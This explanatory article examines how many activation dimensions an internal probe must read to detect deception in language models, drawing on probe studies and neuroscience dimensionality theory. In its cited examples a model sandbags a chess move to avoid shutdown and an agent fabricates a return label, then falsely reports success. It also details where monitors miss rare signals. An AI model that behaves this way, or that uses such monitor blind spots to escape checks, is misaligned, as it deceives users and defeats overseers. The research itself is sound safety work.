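# How much of a model's activation space a monitor must read to detect deception

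## What an internal monitor reads and how its detection is measured

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes millions of intermediate numbers to choose each one. An internal monitor is a program that reads some of these numbers while the model works, turns them into a score, and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind already runs on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

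A monitor for deception works the same way, but deception is a harder target. The monitor should flag when a model misleads its users or developers, ideally even when the visible text shows no sign of it. How many of the model's internal numbers it must read, and which ones, is partly a question about language models and partly an older question from neuroscience and signal processing, where researchers have long had to infer what a large system is doing from a few measurements.

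### Activations and linear probes

A language model is a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token of the text so far. The length of this list is the model's width, d. Each number in the list is called a coordinate or, by loose analogy with a brain cell, a neuron.

Llama-3.3-70B, Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). Each token therefore produces 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 activation values, and a 1,000-token answer produces about 655 million.

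The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

The monitor flags a case if its score, a weighted sum of the activation's d values, exceeds a threshold. The weights define a direction in the d-dimensional space of possible activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. To find the weights, a researcher collects responses labelled deceptive or honest, runs them through the model, saves the activations, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups, usually by logistic regression.

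A response has many tokens and so yields many scores, which the monitor must reduce to one. The simplest way is to average them. McKenzie and colleagues also tried the highest single score, the score at the last token, the highest average over a sliding window, and averages that weight some tokens more than others.

### What counts as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use the term strategic deception only for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a broader concept that is easier to test. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose.

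Deception is different from error. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle because its training data had the wrong year is mistaken, and a good deception monitor should not flag it. The same goes for a model that developers have trained to say the sky is green, if the training also changed its belief.

Researchers need a practical test of what a model believes, and they usually get one by asking it the same question twice. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer, then asked it again under pressure. In one of their examples, a model picks the winning chess move when the prompt describes it as a strong player, but a different move when the prompt says it will be shut down for playing too well. If the two answers conflicted, the case became a candidate lie. A second model with access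 to the full facts then reviewed the candidates, and its review changed about a quarter of the labels.

A model can also mislead without directly contradicting any of its beliefs, by hiding what it did or what it is aiming at. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, report to the user with the record of what happened. It counts a report as deceptive if it makes a false claim, is evasive about a known problem, or omits a known fact that it should have mentioned. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so, which is an honest failure. Another typed up its own label, emailed it under the original filename, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

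These definitions differ because Zhang and colleagues judge the report and make no claim about intent, while Smith and colleagues focus on intent. A probe learns whatever distinction its labels mark, so "deceptive" means deceptive under the rule used to label the data, and "honest" covers everything else, including sincere mistakes.

### Variance and separation

Most of the variation in a model's activations reflects the topic, the language, the format and the length of the answer, and has nothing to do with honesty. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports that a few directions dominate the activations averaged over a response, and that the first of them tracks the response's length.

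Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The first principal component (PC) of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. Each later component, up to the d-th, is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The eigenspectrum is the list of variances along these components, from largest to smallest.

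In an invented example with two coordinates, response length shifts x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, with a standard deviation of 5, and each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Deception raises x₁ by 1.5 and lowers x₂ by 1.5. Among honest cases, the first PC is the diagonal along which both coordinates rise together, and it accounts for 98% of the variance. The second PC, the difference between the two coordinates, accounts for the other 2%.

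The separation, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures how well a score built from these coordinates distinguishes the two groups. It is the distance between the mean deceptive score and the mean honest score, divided by the standard deviation of the score within a group. For x₁ alone, the means lie 1.5 apart and the standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1, so d′ is 0.29. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels the shared length effect, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.41. The means of this new score lie 3 apart, so d′ rises to 2.12.

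### AUROC, false positives and prevalence

Published studies more often report the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler reading than its name: draw one deceptive and one honest case at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the deceptive one scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a standard result ties the two measures together:

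AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A separation of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, 2 gives 0.92, and 3 gives 0.98.

Neither number says what happens when the monitor goes live, because a live monitor has a threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest cases that end up above it. Whoever runs the monitor usually decides what FPR is tolerable, sets the threshold to match, and then asks what share of the deceptive cases it catches. For the invented example:

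| What the monitor scores | Gap between means | Standard deviation | d′ | AUROC | Deceptive cases caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 1.5 | 5.10 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 2% |
| First PC (x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 10.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Difference (x₁ − x₂) | 3 | 1.41 | 2.12 | 0.93 | 42% |

Even in the last row, where the AUROC looks excellent, the monitor misses more than half of the deception. Real scores may not follow bell curves, which can widen the gap between the AUROC and the share of deception caught. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a monitor for agents that obey malicious instructions planted in their tools' output. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe action.

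An FPR also depends on whether one counts tokens, responses or whole tasks. Cooney and colleagues re-ran a well-known deception probe whose published code had set the 1% threshold by counting tokens. When they counted responses instead, the share of deception the probe caught on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Prevalence, the share of all cases that are deceptive, doesn't affect d′, AUROC or FPR, because none of them depends on the relative sizes of the deceptive and honest groups. It does affect how likely an alarm is to be correct. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, an FPR of 1% produces about ten false alarms for every deceptive response, including those the monitor misses.

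### Ways of reading part of the space

A monitor need not receive all d coordinates. The read dimension, M, is the number of values it receives per activation. There are several quite different ways to reduce the d coordinates to M values.

The crudest method is to keep only a random subset of the coordinates. A random projection instead computes M sums over all d coordinates, each with its own random weights. Neither method requires knowledge of the model.

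Keeping the top M principal components requires a sample of activations but no labels. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, do this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the 70-billion-parameter model. They reduce its activations from 4,096 coordinates to 100 principal components, then look for the components on which a deception probe generalizes to new situations.

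A monitor can also be a sparse probe, which reads only a few neurons picked by hand or by algorithm. The knowledge of which neurons matter normally comes from labelled examples. Superposition complicates the choice, because a model can store more features than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions, so that one neuron takes part in many unrelated features. To undo the overlap, researchers train a separate network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites each activation as a few active features from a large dictionary, and a sparse probe can then choose among those features instead of neurons.

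A monitor can also read fewer layers or tokens. This reduces the number of activations it reads but not the width of each, and it can be combined with any of the methods above. Most probes already do this. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of the model, and McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of 80. One of Cooney and colleagues' probes reads even less. After the model has answered, the monitor prompts the model to say whether it lied, and the probe reads one layer at the single token where the model answers yes or no.

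All the ways of reducing the width, except SAE features, which involve a nonlinear step, give the monitor y = Ra, where a is the activation and R is an M × d matrix. For a random subset, each row of R contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros; for the top PCs, each row is one of the components. A linear probe on y with weights v computes v·(Ra) = (Rᵀv)·a, so it is equivalent to a probe on the full activation whose weights are a weighted sum of the rows of R. A full-width linear probe can therefore compute any score that a linear probe on y can.

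### Why read less than everything

If a full reading can do whatever a partial one can, the reason to prefer the partial one has to be practical. Saving computation is a weak reason. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that running Llama-3.3-70B takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, of which roughly 70 billion are multiplications. A linear probe on one layer takes 8,192 multiplications. Probing all 80 layers would take 655,360, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the model itself performs.

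This holds only if the monitor can reuse activations that the model has already computed. Sometimes it can't, for example because the company that owns the model doesn't expose them. Zhang and colleagues replayed transcripts from nine frontier models through a smaller open-weight model to get activations to probe. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) points out that such a replay requires a full extra run of the second model, which cancels most of the probe's savings in compute over a monitor that only reads the text.

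At two bytes per number, storing the 655,360 numbers behind one token of Llama-3.3-70B takes about 1.3 megabytes. A 1,000-token answer takes 1.3 gigabytes, and a million such answers take 1.3 petabytes. A monitor that scores activations as they appear can then discard them, but anyone who wants to train a probe, or re-examine last month's traffic with a better one, has to keep them or recompute them. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk for probes that read one layer, and note that storage and loading time grow with every layer added. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) identifies loading as the main burden in preparing saved activations for its probes. Cutting each activation from 8,192 numbers to 100 would shrink the archive about eightyfold.

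The other reason is that labelled examples are scarce. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on 3,175 labelled examples, and deception is harder to label than a request for malware. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. Zhang and colleagues found so few real cases of concealment and evasive wording that they had a language model write more.

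A full-width probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 weights. If there are fewer training examples than weights, some choice of weights and threshold will almost certainly sort the training set perfectly, even if the labels were random. A perfect fit to the training set is therefore not evidence that the probe has found deception. Researchers limit this overfitting by penalising large weights, and giving the probe fewer inputs also helps.

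Whether a monitor can detect deception depends on whether any weighting of the M numbers it reads gives a useful d′, and on whether its builders can find that weighting from the labelled examples they have. In the invented example, a monitor that reads only the first PC has lost the signal, and more labelled data cannot recover it. A monitor that reads both x₁ and x₂ can reach a d′ of 2.12 by subtracting one from the other, but it gets zero if it adds them. Reading more numbers never lowers the best achievable d′, but with a fixed number of labelled examples, it can make the best weighting harder to find.

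## Recovering population activity from a small sample of neurons

Neuroscientists have always had to work with a small read dimension. An electrode array in a monkey's motor cortex records a hundred or so neurons out of roughly 500 million, and researchers use those recordings to describe the whole region's activity. In the Simons Foundation article *The Dimension Question*, the statistician John Cunningham worries that brain activity may look simple only because the samples are so small.

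The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every 7.4 years. At that rate, they won't be able to record whole circuits for another 100 to 200 years, so for now they must work from small samples. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) worked out when a small sample is enough. Their theory addresses first how many dimensions the activity fills, then how many neurons researchers must record to recover its shape accurately.

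### The participation ratio

Recording M neurons at one moment gives M firing rates, which define a point in M-dimensional space, just as an activation is a point in d-dimensional space. As an animal moves its arm, the point traces a curve. Gao and colleagues compared 20 published experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects, and found that the curve usually stays close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the number of recorded neurons. In one recording of 993 neurons, 12 dimensions captured a large share of the variance.

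To count dimensions they use the participation ratio, which they compute from the eigenspectrum μ₁, μ₂, … of the recorded activity:

D = (μ₁ + μ₂ + …)² / (μ₁² + μ₂² + …)

D is 1 if all the variance lies along one principal component, and M if M components share it equally. For eigenspectra typical of neural recordings, the top D components hold about 80% to 90% of the variance.

Squaring the variances gives the large ones most of the influence. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that an extra component with a tiny variance barely changes the result. In the previous section's invented two-coordinate example, the components have variances of 51 (response length) and 1 (the difference that reveals deception), so D is 1.04. By this measure the activity is essentially one-dimensional, and that dimension is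 response length, which is useless for detecting deception.

The participation ratio also comes out too low when the sample is small. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for P inputs and Q recorded neurons:

1/D(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/D(true)

The effect appeared in a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates per activation. With only a tenth of the 483 sentences per language, the standard estimate fell well short of the corrected one. The rule implies that research on deception, where examples are scarce, can underestimate dimensionality. If the activations of deceptive responses had a true dimensionality of 200 (an invented figure), 3,000 examples would give a measured value of about 180, and 50 examples would give about 40.

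### Neural task complexity

Gao and colleagues attribute low dimensionality mostly to the simplicity of the animals' tasks. Suppose a monkey reaches for a target in T = 600 milliseconds, and its neural activity takes a time τ, the autocorrelation time, to change appreciably. The activity can move into a new dimension only about once every τ, so it can explore at most √(2/π) · T/τ dimensions, or about 0.8 T/τ.

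If the monkey reaches in many directions, the angle of the reach is a second parameter. Angles span 2π radians, and activity changes appreciably only over some angular distance Δ. Multiplying the two limits gives the neural task complexity (NTC) of the experiment:

NTC = (2/π) · (T/τ) · (2π/Δ)

In general, the NTC is a constant times the product of the ranges of all the task parameters, divided by the product of the distances over which activity changes. Gao and colleagues prove that the dimensionality can exceed neither the NTC nor the number of recorded neurons:

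D ≤ min(M, NTC)

They checked this on recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys, H and G, that reached for targets in eight directions.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons (M) | 109 | 42 |
| Autocorrelation time (τ) | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Angular correlation length (Δ) | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Dimensionality (D) | 7.1 | 4.6 |

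In both animals, D is far below M but not far below the NTC. So the task limits the dimensionality, and recording more neurons would not raise it much. If the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, D would stay under 10.5 and 8.6 even in a recording of the entire motor cortex. The data support this as far as they can be used to test it. When Gao and colleagues dropped two thirds of monkey H's neurons or half of monkey G's, the dimensionality hardly changed, but it rose when they analysed longer stretches of movement.

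D can be well below the NTC, its upper bound. Gao and colleagues also simulated a network whose wiring amplifies activity along a few directions, and its D was 40 while its NTC was 102. Comparing D with the NTC therefore shows whether activity is low-dimensional because of the task or because of the circuit.

The same caution should apply to language models, though this is an inference from the theory and not a published result. Activations measured on a narrow set of prompts may be low-dimensional because the prompts are so similar. If every test case is a short answer about a company's finances, the activations are likely to vary along few dimensions, and a monitor that reads just enough to capture that variation may read too little to cover the model's other behavior.

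### Random projections

A recording can have the right dimensionality and still distort the shape of the activity, for instance by placing two very different patterns close together. Gao and colleagues used the mathematics of random projections to bound this distortion.

If the N coordinates of a fixed vector are added up with random weights drawn from a bell curve, the square of the sum is, on average, proportional to the vector's squared length. One such square is a poor estimate, but the average of M of them gives the length with a typical error of about 1/√(2M), which is 7% for M = 100 and 2% for M = 1,000. This error does not depend on N, much as a poll's margin of error depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the country's population. The distance between two activity patterns is the length of the vector between them, so M random sums preserve distances too.

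With many patterns there are many distances, and some will be unlucky. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984, says how many sums it takes to keep all of them accurate at once. Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, write it with explicit constants. Let ε be the distortion, meaning the largest fractional error in any distance after correcting for the overall shrinkage. For P points, a small ε, and a chance of at most δ that the projection fails, it is enough to have

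M ≥ (8 ln P + 4 ln(2/δ)) / ε²

For a distortion of 20% and a failure chance of 5%, this works out to about 1,750 sums for a thousand points and 3,130 for a million. The number of sums needed less than doubles because the chance of a large error in any one distance falls exponentially as more sums are added.

The activity during a reach is a smooth curve or surface (a manifold) with infinitely many points, so we can't count them. But neighbouring points are distorted by nearly the same amount, so we can cover the manifold with small patches and control the error in each one. The number of patches grows exponentially with K, the number of parameters that describe the manifold, so its logarithm grows in proportion to K. The review *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) reports that the required number of projections depends linearly on the manifold's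 own dimension and only logarithmically on the number of neurons. It adds that if the data lie in a flat K-dimensional space, the top K principal components preserve them perfectly, while random sums need more than K.

These formulas give numbers that are sufficient but often much larger than necessary. Lahiri and colleagues found that an earlier bound for manifolds was more than a hundred times looser than their own, which was still well above the number needed in simulations. In their simulations with 1,000 coordinates, 200 random sums or fewer were enough for a distortion of 20%.

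### How many neurons to record

Translated into neuroscience, the sufficient condition of Gao and colleagues is

M = (K/ε²) · (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

K is the number of task parameters, which is one if only time varies and two if time and angle both vary. The required number of neurons is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the distortion, so halving the distortion takes four times as many neurons. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the NTC, so a much richer task needs only a few more neurons as long as it adds no new parameters. It also grows only with the logarithm of N, the total number of neurons in the region, which is why 500 million unrecorded neurons raise it so little. The theory does not specify the values of the three constants c.

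Gao and colleagues estimated the constants by simulating smooth random manifolds. The effect of N levelled off at around 10,000 neurons, and a simpler formula fitted the results:

M ≈ (log₁₀ NTC + 3.5 K) / ε²

The simpler formula has no K in front of the first term because log NTC already grows in proportion to K.

They then planned a hypothetical experiment in which a monkey reaches for points all over a sphere. The task has three parameters, time and two angles, so K = 3. Correlation lengths from the existing recordings give an NTC of about 25. For a distortion of 20%, the formula gives (1.4 + 10.5)/0.04, or roughly 300 neurons, mostly because of the 3.5K term, which equals 10.5. A task ten times as complex with the same three parameters would need only 25 more neurons, but a distortion of 10% would need about 1,200 in total.

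For a language model, N is the width d, but K is hard to determine because nobody has a list of the parameters along which prompts vary. If there were 20, the formula's second term alone would come to 1,750 readings per activation at 20% distortion, and at 94 it would exceed the full width of Llama-3.3-70B. These figures extrapolate from a formula fitted to manifolds with one and two parameters, but they suggest that a few hundred readings are enough for simple tasks and may not be enough for open-ended text.

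The argument so far assumes random sums of all the neurons, but an electrode records single neurons. Reading single neurons is equivalent to a random projection only if the manifold lies at a random angle to the neuron axes, so that every pattern of activity involves many neurons. Gao and colleagues tested whether real brains satisfy this condition. They treated monkey H's 109 recorded neurons and monkey G's 42 as if each set were a complete circuit, and reduced each set to M numbers, either by picking M neurons at random or by taking M random sums. For each M and each length of movement, they repeated this 200 times and recorded the distortion that 95% of the repetitions stayed below.

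Random neurons did about as well as random sums. With both methods, the number of readings needed for a given distortion rose linearly with the logarithm of the movement's duration, as the theory predicts. The test is a fair one for the manifold's angle, but its "complete circuit" has at most 109 neurons, so it can't show that they represent the other 500 million.

### Single trials

These results all concern averaged activity. Gao and colleagues averaged monkey H's activity over 145 to 148 reaches in each direction before computing anything, which removes most of the noise. A deception monitor has to judge one response at a time, so it can't reduce noise this way.

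Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, give conditions for single trials. In their setup, the activity lies near a K-dimensional flat subspace (so K now counts linear dimensions, not task parameters), each neuron is noisy with a signal-to-noise ratio SNR, and the experimenter records M neurons over P trials. Estimating the dimensionality and decoding single trials accurately requires, roughly,

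M > K, P > K, and SNR · √(MP) > K

Some patterns become impossible to tell apart when there are fewer readings than dimensions, and some never show up in the data when there are fewer trials than dimensions. Under the last condition, neurons and trials can partly substitute for each other when the signal is weak. For example, if K is 20 and the SNR is 0.1, the product MP must exceed 40,000. Recording 200 neurons over 200 trials would just reach that threshold, as would 100 neurons over 400 trials.

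In a simulation with 5,000 neurons, K = 20 and an SNR of 5, decoding was accurate on one side of a sharp boundary and failed on the other. Near this boundary, the short conditions underestimate how many neurons and trials are needed. With equal numbers of recorded neurons and trials, the full formula behind these conditions puts the boundary at about 75 of each, not 20.

For a monitor, M affects whether the activations it reads preserve the signal, and P affects whether its builders can learn where to look. But the SNR in these conditions describes the K-dimensional activity as a whole. A direction that matters in one response out of a thousand contributes very little to that activity, so finding it would probably take many more trials than the formula gives, or labels that identify the relevant trials.

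Byron Yu's group reached a similar view after recording 80 neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys over 1,200 trials, according to the Simons Foundation. They found that subsets of the data had much the same dominant dimensions as the whole. Yu expects more complex tasks to need more neurons and more time. Researchers who later recorded 10,000 neurons in mice looking at natural images found around a thousand dimensions.

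### Electrodes that mix several neurons

An electrode often picks up spikes from several neurons at once. Researchers normally try to work out which neuron produced each spike, a process called spike sorting that can take a skilled person several hours for 100 electrodes. If random sums preserve the shape of the population's activity, sorting may be unnecessary, because an unsorted electrode records the summed activity of nearby neurons.

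In *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting*, Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues (2019) repeated three published studies of monkeys' motor cortex using unsorted spikes. One of the original studies had found that neural activity rotates during a reach, in a plane that holds 23% of the variance. The unsorted data showed the same rotation, in planes that held 21% to 23%. As the theory predicted, the squared distortion was proportional to the logarithm of the activity's complexity and inversely proportional to the number of electrodes.

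The mixing left the rotation, a large pattern, almost unchanged, but a comparison between directions held up less well. The original study had found that while a monkey prepares to move, activity varies mostly along directions that don't drive its muscles. The ratio of this variation to that along the muscle-driving directions was 5.6 with sorted neurons. It fell to 3.8 with one setting of the spike detector and to about 2 with two stricter ones, where it was no longer statistically significant. Trautmann and colleagues attributed this to a lack of data.

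Trautmann and colleagues also simulated the case in which mixing loses most of the signal, because neurons on the same electrode tend to change their activity in opposite directions and their sum nearly cancels. The researchers found no such opposition among neighbouring neurons in their recordings. In the invented example, however, deception moves x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, so an electrode that added them would miss it. A random projection gives the coordinates different random weights, which makes an exact cancellation unlikely.

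### The assumptions, applied to a model

The theory requires activity to be spread over many neurons. Gao and colleagues measure how concentrated it is by dividing the largest coordinate of each activity pattern by the pattern's length and averaging the results. A pattern with only one active neuron scores 1. The average was 0.34 for monkey H and 0.43 for monkey G, compared with about 0.27 for simulated activity with no preference for single neurons. In further simulations, random neurons and random sums worked equally well when the score was 0.27. As activity became more concentrated, random neurons did worse than random sums because they were more likely to miss an important neuron.

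A monitor that reads a random sample of coordinates can miss a deception signal confined to a few of them. Suppose it reads 300 of 8,192 coordinates, chosen at random, and the whole signal is in ten. It then has a 69% chance of reading none of the ten. If it instead read 300 random sums of all the coordinates, every sum would include all ten. A good score on the measure above would not rule out a miss, because the measure describes typical activity, which can be spread evenly over all the coordinates even when a rare signal occupies only a few.

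The theory also assumes that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones. Gao and colleagues note that this can fail in a brain because neurons with different jobs may sit in different places, a task may involve several regions, and a region may contain several types of cell. They advise applying the theory to each region separately. Someone monitoring a language model has an advantage because they can pick coordinates at random from the whole activation, while an electrode records only nearby neurons. But different layers are probably more like different brain regions, so a result about one layer may not hold for the next.

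Averaging is the hardest assumption to carry over to a deception monitor. An unusual event in one reach out of 147 moves the average by less than 1% of the event's size. Gao and colleagues note that averaging removes fluctuations in an animal's internal state, such as its attention. It would also remove deception by a model that is usually honest, however many neurons the monitor read.

### How preserved distances can hide a rare signal

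Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only distances between points on a particular manifold. In the invented example without its noise, honest responses lie on the line x₁ = x₂, at a position that depends on their length. This line is a smooth manifold with K = 1. A monitor that reads only x₁ preserves every distance along it, after a correction for shrinkage. With M = 1, the distortion is zero and the dimensionality is 1, so reading x₁ alone misses nothing by the theory's standards.

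If an honest response is at (0, 0), a slightly shorter deceptive one would be at (−1.5, −1.5) based on length alone, and deception then moves it to (0, −3). The two responses are 3 apart in the full space, but the monitor reads 0 for both. The guarantee did not cover this distance because it applied only to distances between honest responses.

Including deceptive responses in the manifold helps, but the same fractional error is larger in absolute terms over a longer distance. Trautmann and colleagues warn that a signal with little variance may be distorted more, relative to its size, than one with a lot. In the example, deception moves a response by 2.1. If one honest response is long enough to exceed another by 10 in each coordinate, the two are 14.1 apart, and a 20% error in that distance is 2.8. A method that looks for deception by comparing such distances could easily miss it, because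 the error is larger than the shift deception causes.

A random projection has one advantage for rare signals, which is that its weights can be chosen without looking at the data, so the guarantee can extend to deceptive responses that nobody has found yet. If the degree of deception counts as one more task parameter, K rises by one, and the fitted formula gives about 88 additional readings for a distortion of 20%, though this is also an inference from the theory. With those readings, the projection would keep an honest response and its deceptive counterpart about as far apart as they were, relative to everything else. But the separation d′ also depends on how much of the background ends up along the line between them, which the distortion ε does not measure.

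## Why keeping the high-variance dimensions loses rare signals

A random projection ignores the data. The more common way to shorten activations is to run principal component analysis (PCA) on the data and keep the top M components. No other M linear readings preserve more of the variance. If 60 components out of 4,096 hold 99% of the variance, the other 4,036 look like noise that is safe to discard. Neuroscientists have argued for years about whether such low-variance components are noise.

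### The long tail in visual cortex

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. Neurons respond somewhat differently each time the same image appears, and ordinary PCA doesn't separate this noise from the response to the image. The researchers therefore showed each image at least twice and used cross-validated PCA, which counts only the variation along each component that recurs when the image is repeated.

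The variance along the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n. In a spectrum of 10,000 components that follows this rule exactly, the first ten hold 30% of the variance that the images cause. The last 9,000 each hold very little, but dropping them all would lose 24% of that variance.

More generally, researchers describe such spectra as 1/n^α and call α the exponent. A larger exponent means the top components hold more of the variance. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to 1 in monkeys too, though from only 166 neurons. Stringer and colleagues explained the value as a compromise. A smaller exponent would let the neurons carry more information, but nearly identical images could then evoke very different responses. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* (Tatsukawa and Teramae, 2025) proves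 that this sensitivity does less harm than people thought and derives the exponent from the energy cost of neural activity instead.

Human brain activity also has a long tail of low-variance dimensions. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, analysed brain scans of eight people who each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes. Variance fell as a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude in rank, with an exponent of about 1.6. They warn against comparing this exponent with the one from mice, because it depends on the statistical method. Most components far down the tail were too noisy to detect individually, so the researchers averaged over groups of neighbouring ranks.

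The researchers also tested whether a standard method for comparing two people's brains would detect that the tail was missing. The method checks which pairs of images evoke similar responses in each person. When the researchers cut one person's data to the first ten components, the score hardly changed. Someone who relied on that score could discard thousands of reliable dimensions without noticing.

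### Disagreements about the number of dimensions

In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) reanalysed the mouse recordings. In simulations that matched the data, cross-validated PCA consistently underestimated the spectrum's exponent. Their own method gave an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and 1.2 for the rest.

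This correction raises one measure of dimensionality and lowers another. The first ten components have more equal variances than the 1/n rule implies, which makes the participation ratio 1.68 times as large. But variance falls faster in the later components, so the first 357 hold 75% of the total, compared with 902 under the 1/n rule. The published version (2025) stresses the second result and describes the representation as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work had suggested, although a quarter of the variance lies beyond component 357.

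In 2024, Alipasha Vaziri's lab reported recordings of up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the animals' behaviour, but the more neurons the researchers recorded, the more dimensions they could distinguish from noise. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the dimensions had no connection to spontaneous movements or sensory input, and Vaziri says nobody yet knows what they do.

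Other groups find that dimensionality stops growing as more neurons are included. In *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026), Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues recorded between 125 and 520 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex and extrapolated to larger populations, where the participation ratio levelled off by a few thousand neurons. The extrapolation held up well when they tested it on recordings of about 10,000 neurons in another part of the cortex. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, Wang, Mai and colleagues saw the same levelling off in zebrafish. They point out that Vaziri's lab used a different method, and that estimates based on ordinary PCA often level off.

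Both findings can be true at once, because if variance falls as 1/n², the participation ratio never exceeds 2.5, even with a million components that all carry a reliable signal. Perich (2026) argues in *Dimensionality* that much of the confusion comes from using one word for several quantities. Someone building a monitor needs a count that includes low-variance but reliable dimensions.

A small sample lowers other dimension counts as well as the participation ratio. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* notes that the measured number of dimensions in the Stringer recordings grew with the number of images, from about 30 for 32 images to about 1,000 for 2,800. A tail may therefore appear to end only because there is too little data to measure the rest of it.

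### Eigenspectra of language models

Language model activations are easier to study than brain activity because the same text produces the same activations every time, apart from rounding, so researchers don't have to show the model each text twice to find out which dimensions are reliable. The important questions are how much variance the tail of low-variance dimensions holds and whether the model uses it.

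The top components usually account for much of the variance in a model's activations. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that 30 components accounted for 40% to 90% of the variance in activations with about 5,000 coordinates. The activations came from every layer of several models, including Llama-3.1-8B, while the models processed prompts that contained worked examples.

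*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (Jha and Reagen, 2025) studied the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that usually expand an activation into a longer vector, transform it and shrink it again. It found exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3 in small Llama-style models. These are close to the corrected value for the tail in mice, although the mouse value covers only responses to images and the model values cover all the variation.

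They then trained models with wider blocks. In their largest model, with 250 million parameters, widening the block from 768 to 6,144 coordinates raised the participation ratio from 20 to 80, with large swings in between. An entropy-based measure, which gives small variances more weight, rose from 221 to 1,777. Most of the extra width therefore went into low-variance dimensions.

A few coordinates with very large values can distort all such counts. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40. In the middle layers of models with these outliers, one or two principal components hold 50% to 90% of the variance, a share that takes hundreds of components in models without them. The analysis in *Functional Subspace* avoids some of this distortion by scaling every activation to the same length before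 PCA.

A model can use a dimension even if its activations vary little along it. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) compares the variance in six models with the number of dimensions their computation needs. At the final layer, GPT-2 models concentrate their variance in a few directions, while Pythia and Qwen models spread it out. All six still need 70% to 90% of the full width.

A simpler experiment in *Representation biases* (2025) shows that a network can rely on a feature that accounts for little of the variance in its activations. Researchers trained a network to report two yes-or-no features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, although the network had to read both from that layer in the same way. The first several principal components separated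 the inputs by the easy feature and showed little trace of the hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) speculates that brains may have the same bias, in which case their most interesting signals could lie in components that researchers tend to neglect.

If deception is a hard feature in this sense, its variance would be small even in a data set where half the responses were deceptive. Deception would also be rare in ordinary use.

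### How much variance a rare signal adds

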